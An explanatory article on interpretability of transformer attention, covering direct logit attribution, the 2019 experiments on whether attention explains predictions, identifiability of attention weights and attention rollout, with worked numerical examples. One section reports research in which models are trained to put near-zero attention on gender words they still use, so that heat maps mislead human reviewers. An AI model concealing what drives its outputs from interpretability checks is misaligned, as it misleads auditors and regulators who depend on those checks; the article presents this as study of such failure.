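# Do attention weights explain or control transformer outputs?

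## What an attention weight is and how it reaches the output

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, computes as it processes text. At each point in the text, they set how much the network draws on every other point it can reach. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system in *Attention Is All You Need*, and wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models". That hope is understandable because most quantities inside a neural network are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas attention weights form a table of word against word that anyone can colour in and inspect.

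The weights in such a table explain an answer only if they identify the inputs that drove it, but they control the answer if changing them changes the output. An attention weight, or some other signal inside the network, might also serve as a warning that the system has no basis for an answer and should withhold it, which requires neither explanation nor control. Evidence for one of these uses is not evidence for the others, and much of the dispute about attention comes from treating them as one.

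### From text to attention weights

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. If the word "France" affects a prediction five words later, its influence passed through at least one head's attention weights, which is the best reason to take the weights seriously.

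Each head and each feed-forward network adds its output to a running vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the final position with a stored output direction for each token in its vocabulary. To do this, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. This number is the token's logit, the raw score that the model then converts to a probability.

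A head works with three kinds of vector, all of which it computes from the residual stream using matrices learned in training. The position that does the reading supplies a query. Every position available for reading supplies a key and a value vector. The head scores position t by the dot product of the query q with the key kₜ, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

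aₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum over all positions s makes the weights add up to one. If two positions have scores of 2.2 and 0, their weights are 0.90 and 0.10. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because dot products grow with the vectors' length d, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training can barely adjust it. In models that write text from left to right, the head also masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

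The head then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. Because the weights must total one, one position's weight can rise only if others fall, and a head must still place its weight somewhere when no position is a useful match. Elhage and colleagues observed heads placing weight on default tokens with small value vectors, which researchers now call attention sinks. They also stress that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes from them. An attention map shows only which positions the head attends to.

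### What one position adds to a logit

The missing half is not hard to recover. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit for a word y is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original token vector. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, lay out the algebra that carries this split down to single positions. Write u for the output direction of y and W for the head's output matrix. The head's term is u · W(Σₜ aₜvₜ). Matrix multiplication and dot products both act on each part of a sum separately, so the term equals a sum over positions of

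cₜ = aₜ × (u · Wvₜ)

Here cₜ is the contribution of position t, through this one head, to the logit of y. This method is called direct logit attribution. The attention weight is only one of the two factors in cₜ. The other, in brackets, is the value alignment, which measures how far the content carried from position t points towards the word y.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "The capital of France is" and one head at the last position gives a weight of 0.9 to "The", 0.1 to "France" and 0 to the other tokens. The value alignment with "Paris" is 0.05 for "The" and 2.0 for "France". Their contributions to the logit of "Paris" are then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. A heat map of this head would show "The" nine times brighter than "France", although "France" adds more than four times as much to the logit.

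The map also doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the logit. An attention weight is never negative, but a value alignment can be, so a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on a token with an alignment of −1 lowers the logit by 0.9. The map would look the same if the alignment were +1 and the head raised the logit. Elhage and colleagues partly correct the map by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. This dims tokens that receive high weight but have short value vectors. It still can't distinguish a token that favours "Paris" from one that counts against it, or from one whose long value vector is perpendicular to u and matters only for some other word.

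The number of contributions is a further difficulty. The smallest Llama model that Zeng and colleagues steer has 1,024 heads, so a 100-token prompt produces 102,400 direct contributions to a single logit. One head's attention map covers only 100 of these, and it shows only the attention weight, which is the less informative factor in each contribution.

The formula ignores layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it and once more before the model computes the logits. This may not matter much for ranking components. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), readings that skip normalization differed only in magnitude from measured effects that include it. The omission matters more once someone removes a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed a head, froze the output of every later component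 except the normalization factor, and found that a significant part of the lost logit difference came back. Without the head's output, normalization divides by a smaller number, so the remaining logits grow. How much of a model's compensation comes from normalization seems to depend on the setting. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes a few percent of the effect it measured to the final normalization, and rules it out as the explanation there.

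The larger omission is that cₜ doesn't count indirect paths, where a later head or feed-forward network uses what a head wrote. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models depend on such a path. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again, an induction head reads from "Potter" and raises its logit. It can find "Potter" only because a head in the layer below has already written, at that position, that the preceding token was "Harry". Direct logit attribution may credit the upper head with nearly all of the prediction, though the prediction depends on both heads. According to Elhage and colleagues, attention patterns can be read at face value when heads act in isolation, but doing so is misleading when heads use one another's output. Their analysis covers small models without feed-forward networks. In a standard transformer, those networks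 hold two thirds of the parameters, and their non-linear step rules out the same clean split.

So cₜ accounts almost exactly for the last step of the computation. It does not account for how the weights and value vectors were computed, which is most of the computation in a deep model.

### A position is not a word

In the first layer, the vector at each position encodes one token and its place in the sequence. From the second layer on, it also contains information that attention heads in earlier layers moved there from other positions. An arrow from "is" to "France" on an attention map at layer 20 therefore means that a head moved information from the position where "France" was the input token. That information may include content from the rest of the sentence.

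Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how far this mixing goes. They passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through BERT, an early language model in which each position can read in both directions. They then used gradients, which measure how sensitive each internal vector is to each input token, to estimate each token's share of each vector. The share of a position's own token fell steadily with depth, but that token usually remained the largest single contributor, and the material mixed in came mostly from nearby words. The largest contributor can still account for a small part of the vector. For example, if one token contributes 20% and forty others contribute 2% each, the first contributes ten times as much as any other, but 80% of the vector comes from the rest.

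In the more recent *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced hidden vectors through transformer models and concluded that token identity is lost, because by the middle layers the vectors no longer pointed in much the same direction as the original token vectors. This result can be reconciled with that of Brunner and colleagues, since a vector can turn a long way from its starting direction without losing the information. Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping from hidden vectors back to input vectors before looking for the nearest match, and with that help they could usually recover the original token, though less reliably in the last layers. Both results contradict the assumption that a position carries its own word and little else.

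Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and they report that the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. Appearance is an imprecise measure, but the case for attention maps as explanations has often rested on it, so the result should worry anyone who interprets the maps by eye.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

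*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

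They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model works. They also argue that when a design is said to be inherently interpretable, as attention is, that claim needs testing like any other.

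What would count as a test? Jacovi and Goldberg found that the methods in use rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method then fails if it gives different accounts of models that behave identically.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanations differ where inputs and outputs barely do.
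- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Without this a heat map has no clear meaning.

None of these assumptions is safe, and they say explicitly that they do not necessarily endorse the last one, that contributions are independent. Contributions add up independently inside a single head with its weights held fixed, as the formula for cₜ shows, but not across layers. Erasure tests, the most common kind, still rely on the independence assumption. A researcher deletes the tokens the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those tokens and checks whether it stays the same (sufficiency).

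Their last point is that a single counterexample proves little, because an explanation is a simplification and some input will always show where it differs from the model. I expect this to be their least popular point with both sides of the attention debate.

 They ask researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input.

### Correlation, ablation and checked interventions

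The weakest evidence about attention is correlation, where a researcher observes that the weights, or some other internal quantity, vary with the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the field moved from such observations to ablation, in which a researcher removes a component and records what changes. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps the rest of the network closer to its normal operating conditions.

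Ablation provides causal evidence, but it is easy to misinterpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant unless they are removed together. A large drop in performance can overstate a head's importance, because the network may be failing on an internal state that never occurs in normal use. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed head, makes the head look less important than it was.

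Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that the researcher has checked to confirm that it changed the intended quantity and nothing else. The "Paris" example shows why the check matters. Suppose someone cuts the weight on "The" from 0.9 to 0.5. The weights must total one, so the weight on "France" rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The contribution of "The" falls from 0.045 to 0.025, that of "France" rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and the head's total rises from 0.245 to 1.025. The whole increase came from "France", whose weight nobody meant to change. "The" was slightly helping "Paris", but anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that attention to "The" had been suppressing it. Zeng and colleagues avoid this coupling by scaling value vectors instead of weights. Later layers can still react to the change, so even a precise edit at one head can affect the answer in unintended ways.

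### Scoring a system that may decline

A warning signal can be useful on correlation alone, provided that the correlation holds on new questions. Many such signals come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

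High scores can be misleading here too. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a close relative of a probe to predict properties of things from BERT's word vectors, and it scored 0.25 out of a possible 0.27 for the method. When they replaced the correct categories in the data with random ones, the score fell only to 0.23. Because they left the other properties intact, the small drop is less of a problem than they suggest, but it does show that the original score can't be used to distinguish correct categories from random ones.

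A common measure for a warning signal is AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the signal is a confidence score and the positive cases are correct answers, an AUROC of 0.8 means that a random correct answer has an 80% chance of scoring higher than a random incorrect one.

To act on the score, a system needs a threshold above which it answers and below which it abstains. Abstaining here means declining for lack of knowledge or evidence, not refusing a harmful request. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage, the fraction of questions the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces out the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it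 (AURC, where lower is better) summarizes the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets that area as the average of the risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage.

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. Two confidence scores each rank the five answers from most to least confident. Score A's ranking is right, right, wrong, wrong, right, and score B's is right, wrong, right, right, wrong.

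| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk with score A | Risk with score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.67 because each ranks the right answer above the wrong one in four of the six possible pairs. But score A is better for a cautious system that answers two questions in five, while score B is better for one that must answer four in five. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) makes a related objection to AUROC, which is that every declined question uses resources, such as a person's time or a call to a bigger model, and AUROC does not show how many questions are declined.

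Calibration is another separate property. A model is calibrated if answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which questions to answer. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which questions it should abstain from.

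The table also shows how many right answers are lost when the system declines to answer. With score A, the system can avoid every error by answering only two questions, which withholds one right answer. With score B, it has to answer only one question to avoid every error, which withholds two right answers. The model's underlying ability is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the score used to decide when it answers.

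## The 2019 experiments: different attention, same prediction

In 2019 four research groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) framed the debate in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

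Their models were not transformers. The main one was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states using its attention weights, and a classifier turns that average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" is

ŷ = σ(Σₜ aₜ(θ · hₜ))

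where hₜ is the hidden state of word t, θ is a direction the classifier has learned, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Each word has a score, θ · hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. This has the same form as the contributions cₜ in a transformer head, with one layer of attention and almost nothing after it. If attention weights can be read as explanations anywhere, it should be here.

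### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news items and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions about news articles and short synthetic stories, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that word, and with its leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when they deleted the word.

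"Attention is not Explanation" used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking of words by attention matched the rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out scores. τ is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, meaning they agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs. For attention and leave-one-out scores, it was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, barely better than chance.

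When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews and 0.81 on discharge notes of patients with anemia. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the lower correlation, because its hidden state at one word can contain information from the whole text, while the heat map shows the weight as if it belonged to that word alone.

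Because τ counts every pair of words, random ordering among hundreds of irrelevant words could hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace reply to this objection that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet the average τ between those two was more than 0.2 higher than between either one and attention. I find this reply mostly convincing, but they concede that attention might still match the other measures on the top few words. They also say that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth, so a low τ shows that two measures disagree but not which one is wrong.

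### Swapping the weights after training

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had a very high weight and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. In every dataset, they found texts where one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

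They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that place weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search got close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading.

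The formula for ŷ shows how this can happen. If the BiLSTM has spread the review's negative tone across all its hidden states, so that every word has a score of about −4.6, every set of weights gives a probability of about 0.01. Even if the scores differ, any weights that give the same weighted average score give the same prediction, and a typical IMDB review has 179 words, so many sets of weights can do this.

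The main exception was detecting diabetes in discharge notes. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shifting the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in those notes are reliable signs of the diagnosis, so shifting attention away from them removes the evidence for the prediction.

### Removing the highest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the classifier, not whether those states still correspond to particular words. Their models sorted Yahoo questions and film, product and business reviews into five or ten classes. To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights to sum to one again.

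Removing the hidden state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near ties. So the weights carry some information about importance. But the two removals often had almost the same effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that assign weights to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset.

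The top sentence may still have been relevant. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. They therefore removed hidden states one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, the class should change after few removals, and no other ranking should change it after far fewer.

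Other rankings often needed fewer removals than attention. One ordered the hidden states by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, this ordering needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention beat it. Redundant evidence can't explain this gap, because both orderings were tested on the same documents.

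The gradient, which an attention heat map leaves out, was usually a better guide than the attention weight, and multiplying the two often worked slightly better still. We would expect the product to work well because, for a single logit, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is the value alignment, so the product is the contribution cₜ. Serrano and Smith used the probability of the winning class, which also depends on the other classes' logits, but the idea is similar.

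The encoder also affected how much of the document had to be removed before the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder before attention over individual words, it was often a large share. It was much less when the encoder could mix only nearby words, and less still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better.

### The objection that the weights belong to a model

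Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but object to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a fair test needs a second model that itself computes weights different from the first model's for every text and still makes the same predictions.

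Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. Another set of weights can lead to the same prediction without making the first explanation false. No experiment can settle this disagreement about what an explanation is, but they also ran four tests on the yes-or-no classification tasks.

**Uniform weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, where 1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. This removes some of the evidence against attention as an explanation, but it does little to help people who had been relying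 on heat maps of such models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the resulting attention weights. For notes without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal between these ordinary models, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. For short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable. I think that if retraining a model changes its attention weights but not its predictions, adversarial weights look less unusual, but the model's original weights also look less like a stable account of the task.

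"Attention is not not Explanation" froze the BiLSTM's attention weights and trained a simple network that processes each word separately to classify the text using those weights. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simple network. The table shows F1 scores for this test and for the original models.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
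| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, on all four datasets. The gain was largest for diabetes and tiny for SST.

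**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained the kind of adversary they had argued would be fair, rewarding it for matching the original model's predictions and for moving its attention weights away from the original's. On IMDB, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original's F1 score, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690, below the model with uniform weights.

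Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but considerably less easy than the search over individual texts had suggested. They also stress the last row of the table, where the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except anemia. They take this as evidence that, in ordinary training, the attention layer learns something real about which words matter.

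I agree with that conclusion, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The simple network shows that the BiLSTM's weights pick out words that help predict the label, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Similarly, the adversary's failure doesn't show that its weights are unfaithful. The adversary might put its weight on "was" because the hidden state there encodes the tone of the whole review. Its weights would then correctly show which hidden state it used, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

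A later study suggests that the trained adversary's success depends heavily on the task. *Attention is not Explanation* covered question answering and inference between sentences, but Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries only for classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried their method on those other tasks, and the method did not produce different attention weights. A yes-or-no classifier reduces a whole text to one number, so an unusually wide range of weights can give the same result.

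### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained models to produce unusual weights, but they had a more specific aim. They chose words that a model needed for its task and trained it to put little attention on them. To do so, they added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

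In one task, a model had to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender words helped. A BiLSTM scored 96.4% with those words and 93.3% without them. When it was trained with no penalty for attending to gender words, it gave them about 50% of its attention. With a strong penalty, it gave them less than 0.01% and still scored 96.7%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Three readers are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the example shows why a regulator shouldn't accept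 a company's heat map as evidence that its model ignores gender.

How did the models keep using words they barely attended to? The researchers found two ways, using a task where the model had to identify the gender of a person in a biography:

- The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring hidden states before attention was applied. When they set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly.
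- A simpler model with no encoder couldn't move information, so it made the pronouns' vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 on a word with a score of 200 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on a word with a score of 4. When they set the weights on the pronouns to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, which confirms that the model had relied on them through tiny weights.

The manipulation sometimes reduced performance. In a sentiment task where each film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the manipulation moved its attention away from the review. In English-to-German translation, cutting attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6.

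These experiments address Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection because the models actually compute the misleading weights. They show that a heat map's reliability depends on the model's training, which a person looking at the heat map usually can't check. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

### Which claims survive

The weak correlation still holds for recurrent models, and Wiegreffe and Pinter never disputed it. They also confirmed that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction, by training models that produced such weights. The size of the possible difference in weights varies by dataset, and the original search overestimated it.

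*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes Jain and Wallace's findings as a "largely" negative answer to both of their questions. That summary is fair for their BiLSTM classifiers but wrong for their simpler encoder, where attention and gradients agreed well.

The title claim of "Attention is not Explanation" does not hold in general. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that the model's own attention layer may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their own results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less about the results than about how much an explanation must provide.

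### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

A transformer's lower layers mix information between positions as a BiLSTM does, but without recurrence. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with many heads could still behave differently from the attention they tested.

The most direct evidence from 2019 comes from BERT, which Pruthi and colleagues also trained with their penalty. They blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that only a special marker at the start could attend to both. In the sentiment task with irrelevant sentences, they penalized whichever head attended most to the film review. That head's attention on the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. Without the review, BERT's accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. The penalty therefore hid BERT's use of the review with almost no loss of accuracy,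 which it had failed to do with the BiLSTM.

In an algebraic analysis, Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output and value vectors uniquely determine them. A head with n positions has n weights, but its output has only d independent entries, where d is the length of a value vector. If n is greater than d, there are more unknowns than equations, so the weights can change in at least n − d independent ways without changing the output.

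In a hypothetical attention head whose value vectors have one entry each, the three words of a text have values 0, 1 and 2. The head outputs the average of these values, weighted by attention.

| Weight on word 1 (value 0) | Weight on word 2 (value 1) | Weight on word 3 (value 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

Word 2 has nearly all the weight in one row and nearly none in another, but the later parts of the model receive the same input in both cases.

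Attention weights must be positive and sum to one, which limits how they can change without changing the output. Without those rules, the weight on word 1 could be 7 or −7, since word 1's value is 0, and there would be two independent ways to change the weights and keep the same output. The sum rule leaves only one, which is to add some amount to the weights on words 1 and 3 and subtract twice that amount from the weight on word 2. Keeping the weights positive then limits how large the amount can be.

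Brunner and colleagues had already accounted in their proof for the rules that attention weights must sum to one and cannot be negative. The sum rule removes one dimension of freedom, leaving at least n − d − 1, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the head's value vectors. The second rule removes none, because softmax weights are always above zero and can therefore be lowered at least slightly, although the possible change can be tiny when one position has almost all the weight. BERT's heads have value vectors of 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change one position's weights without changing the head's output.

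In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a stronger restriction, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. A head must be able to compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. Since these vectors are short, typically 64 entries, the head can't produce every possible table of weights for a long text. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative tables for each. All the alternatives preserved the head's output, but the head could not have computed any of them.

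This shows that most, but not necessarily all, alternatives are out of reach. Random tables are very unlikely to have the special structure that short queries and keys impose, so a random sample would miss the exceptions. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had thought, but can still be non-unique.

Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues call what remains "effective attention". In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges as texts get longer. BERT's middle layers put a lot of ordinary attention on the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

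Effective attention is unique, but it can be a strange description of what the head did. In the three-word example, it is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for every row of the table. Word 3 therefore appears most important even in the second row, where the head took almost everything from word 2. The numbers also don't sum to one, and in other cases some are negative.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to repair this with a version that does sum to one. They argue that uniqueness matters because a causal explanation must support the claim that different attention would have changed the prediction. They report that ordinary weights and the adversarial weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter reduce to the same version, up to rounding, and that replacing it with another changes the prediction. They also claim to prove that this version never contains negative weights, but if the weights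 in the three-word head are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, their method turns them into about −0.15, 0.33 and 0.82.

I think the algebra matters less for explanation than either side suggests. The model computes the weights, so anyone with access can read them directly instead of inferring them from the head's output. The head took its output from word 2 in the second row of the table and from word 3 in the third row, and the contributions cₜ record this correctly in both cases. The algebra shows only that the head didn't need those particular weights to produce that output.

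## Methods that turn attention into input importance

The contributions cₜ describe what one head takes from each position, but someone checking a model's answer usually wants a single score for each input word across all heads and layers. A method that computes this score from attention weights has to account for the value vectors, trace information through layers that mix positions, and assign a weight to each head. Most researchers test the scores by deleting words and checking how the output changes.

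### Measuring what the head adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the attention weight of position t with the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream on its behalf:

‖aₜWvₜ‖ = aₜ × ‖Wvₜ‖

Here vₜ is the value vector, W is the head's output matrix, and the bars stand for length. Elhage and colleagues' corrected heat maps are based on the same idea.

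The correction made punctuation and special markers look much less important in BERT. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the special markers that open a text and separate its parts. The vectors they read from these tokens were short, so the tokens added little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two factors largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated.

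Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were unrelated to frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

However, like Elhage and colleagues' heat maps, the score doesn't account for direction. If one position adds a vector of length 3 and another adds its opposite, both score 3 even though the vectors cancel out. The score also measures only one layer, so it applies to positions rather than words.

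### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tackled the mixing across layers. Their method, attention rollout, starts with a table Aₗ of the attention weights in each layer l, averaged over heads. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they mix the table half and half with the identity matrix I, in which every position reads only itself. They then multiply the tables of all L layers:

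Mₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I

R = M_L × … × M₂ × M₁

Each entry of R estimates how much of an input token has reached a position at the top of the network.

Suppose a two-layer model takes the input "not good" and predicts from the second position. In this invented example, the second position gives 0.8 of its attention to the first position and 0.2 to itself in layer 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. The first position attends only to itself in both layers. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the second position's weights to 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 1, and 0.05 and 0.95 in layer 2. Rollout multiplies these weights along each path from the second position back to an input word, then adds the products for paths that end at the same word.

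| Path back from the second position | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the first position to "not" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Through the second position to "not" | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Through the second position to "good" | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

"Not" therefore scores 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43. Its weight in layer 2's attention map is only 0.1, because layer 1 had already moved most of its influence to the second position.

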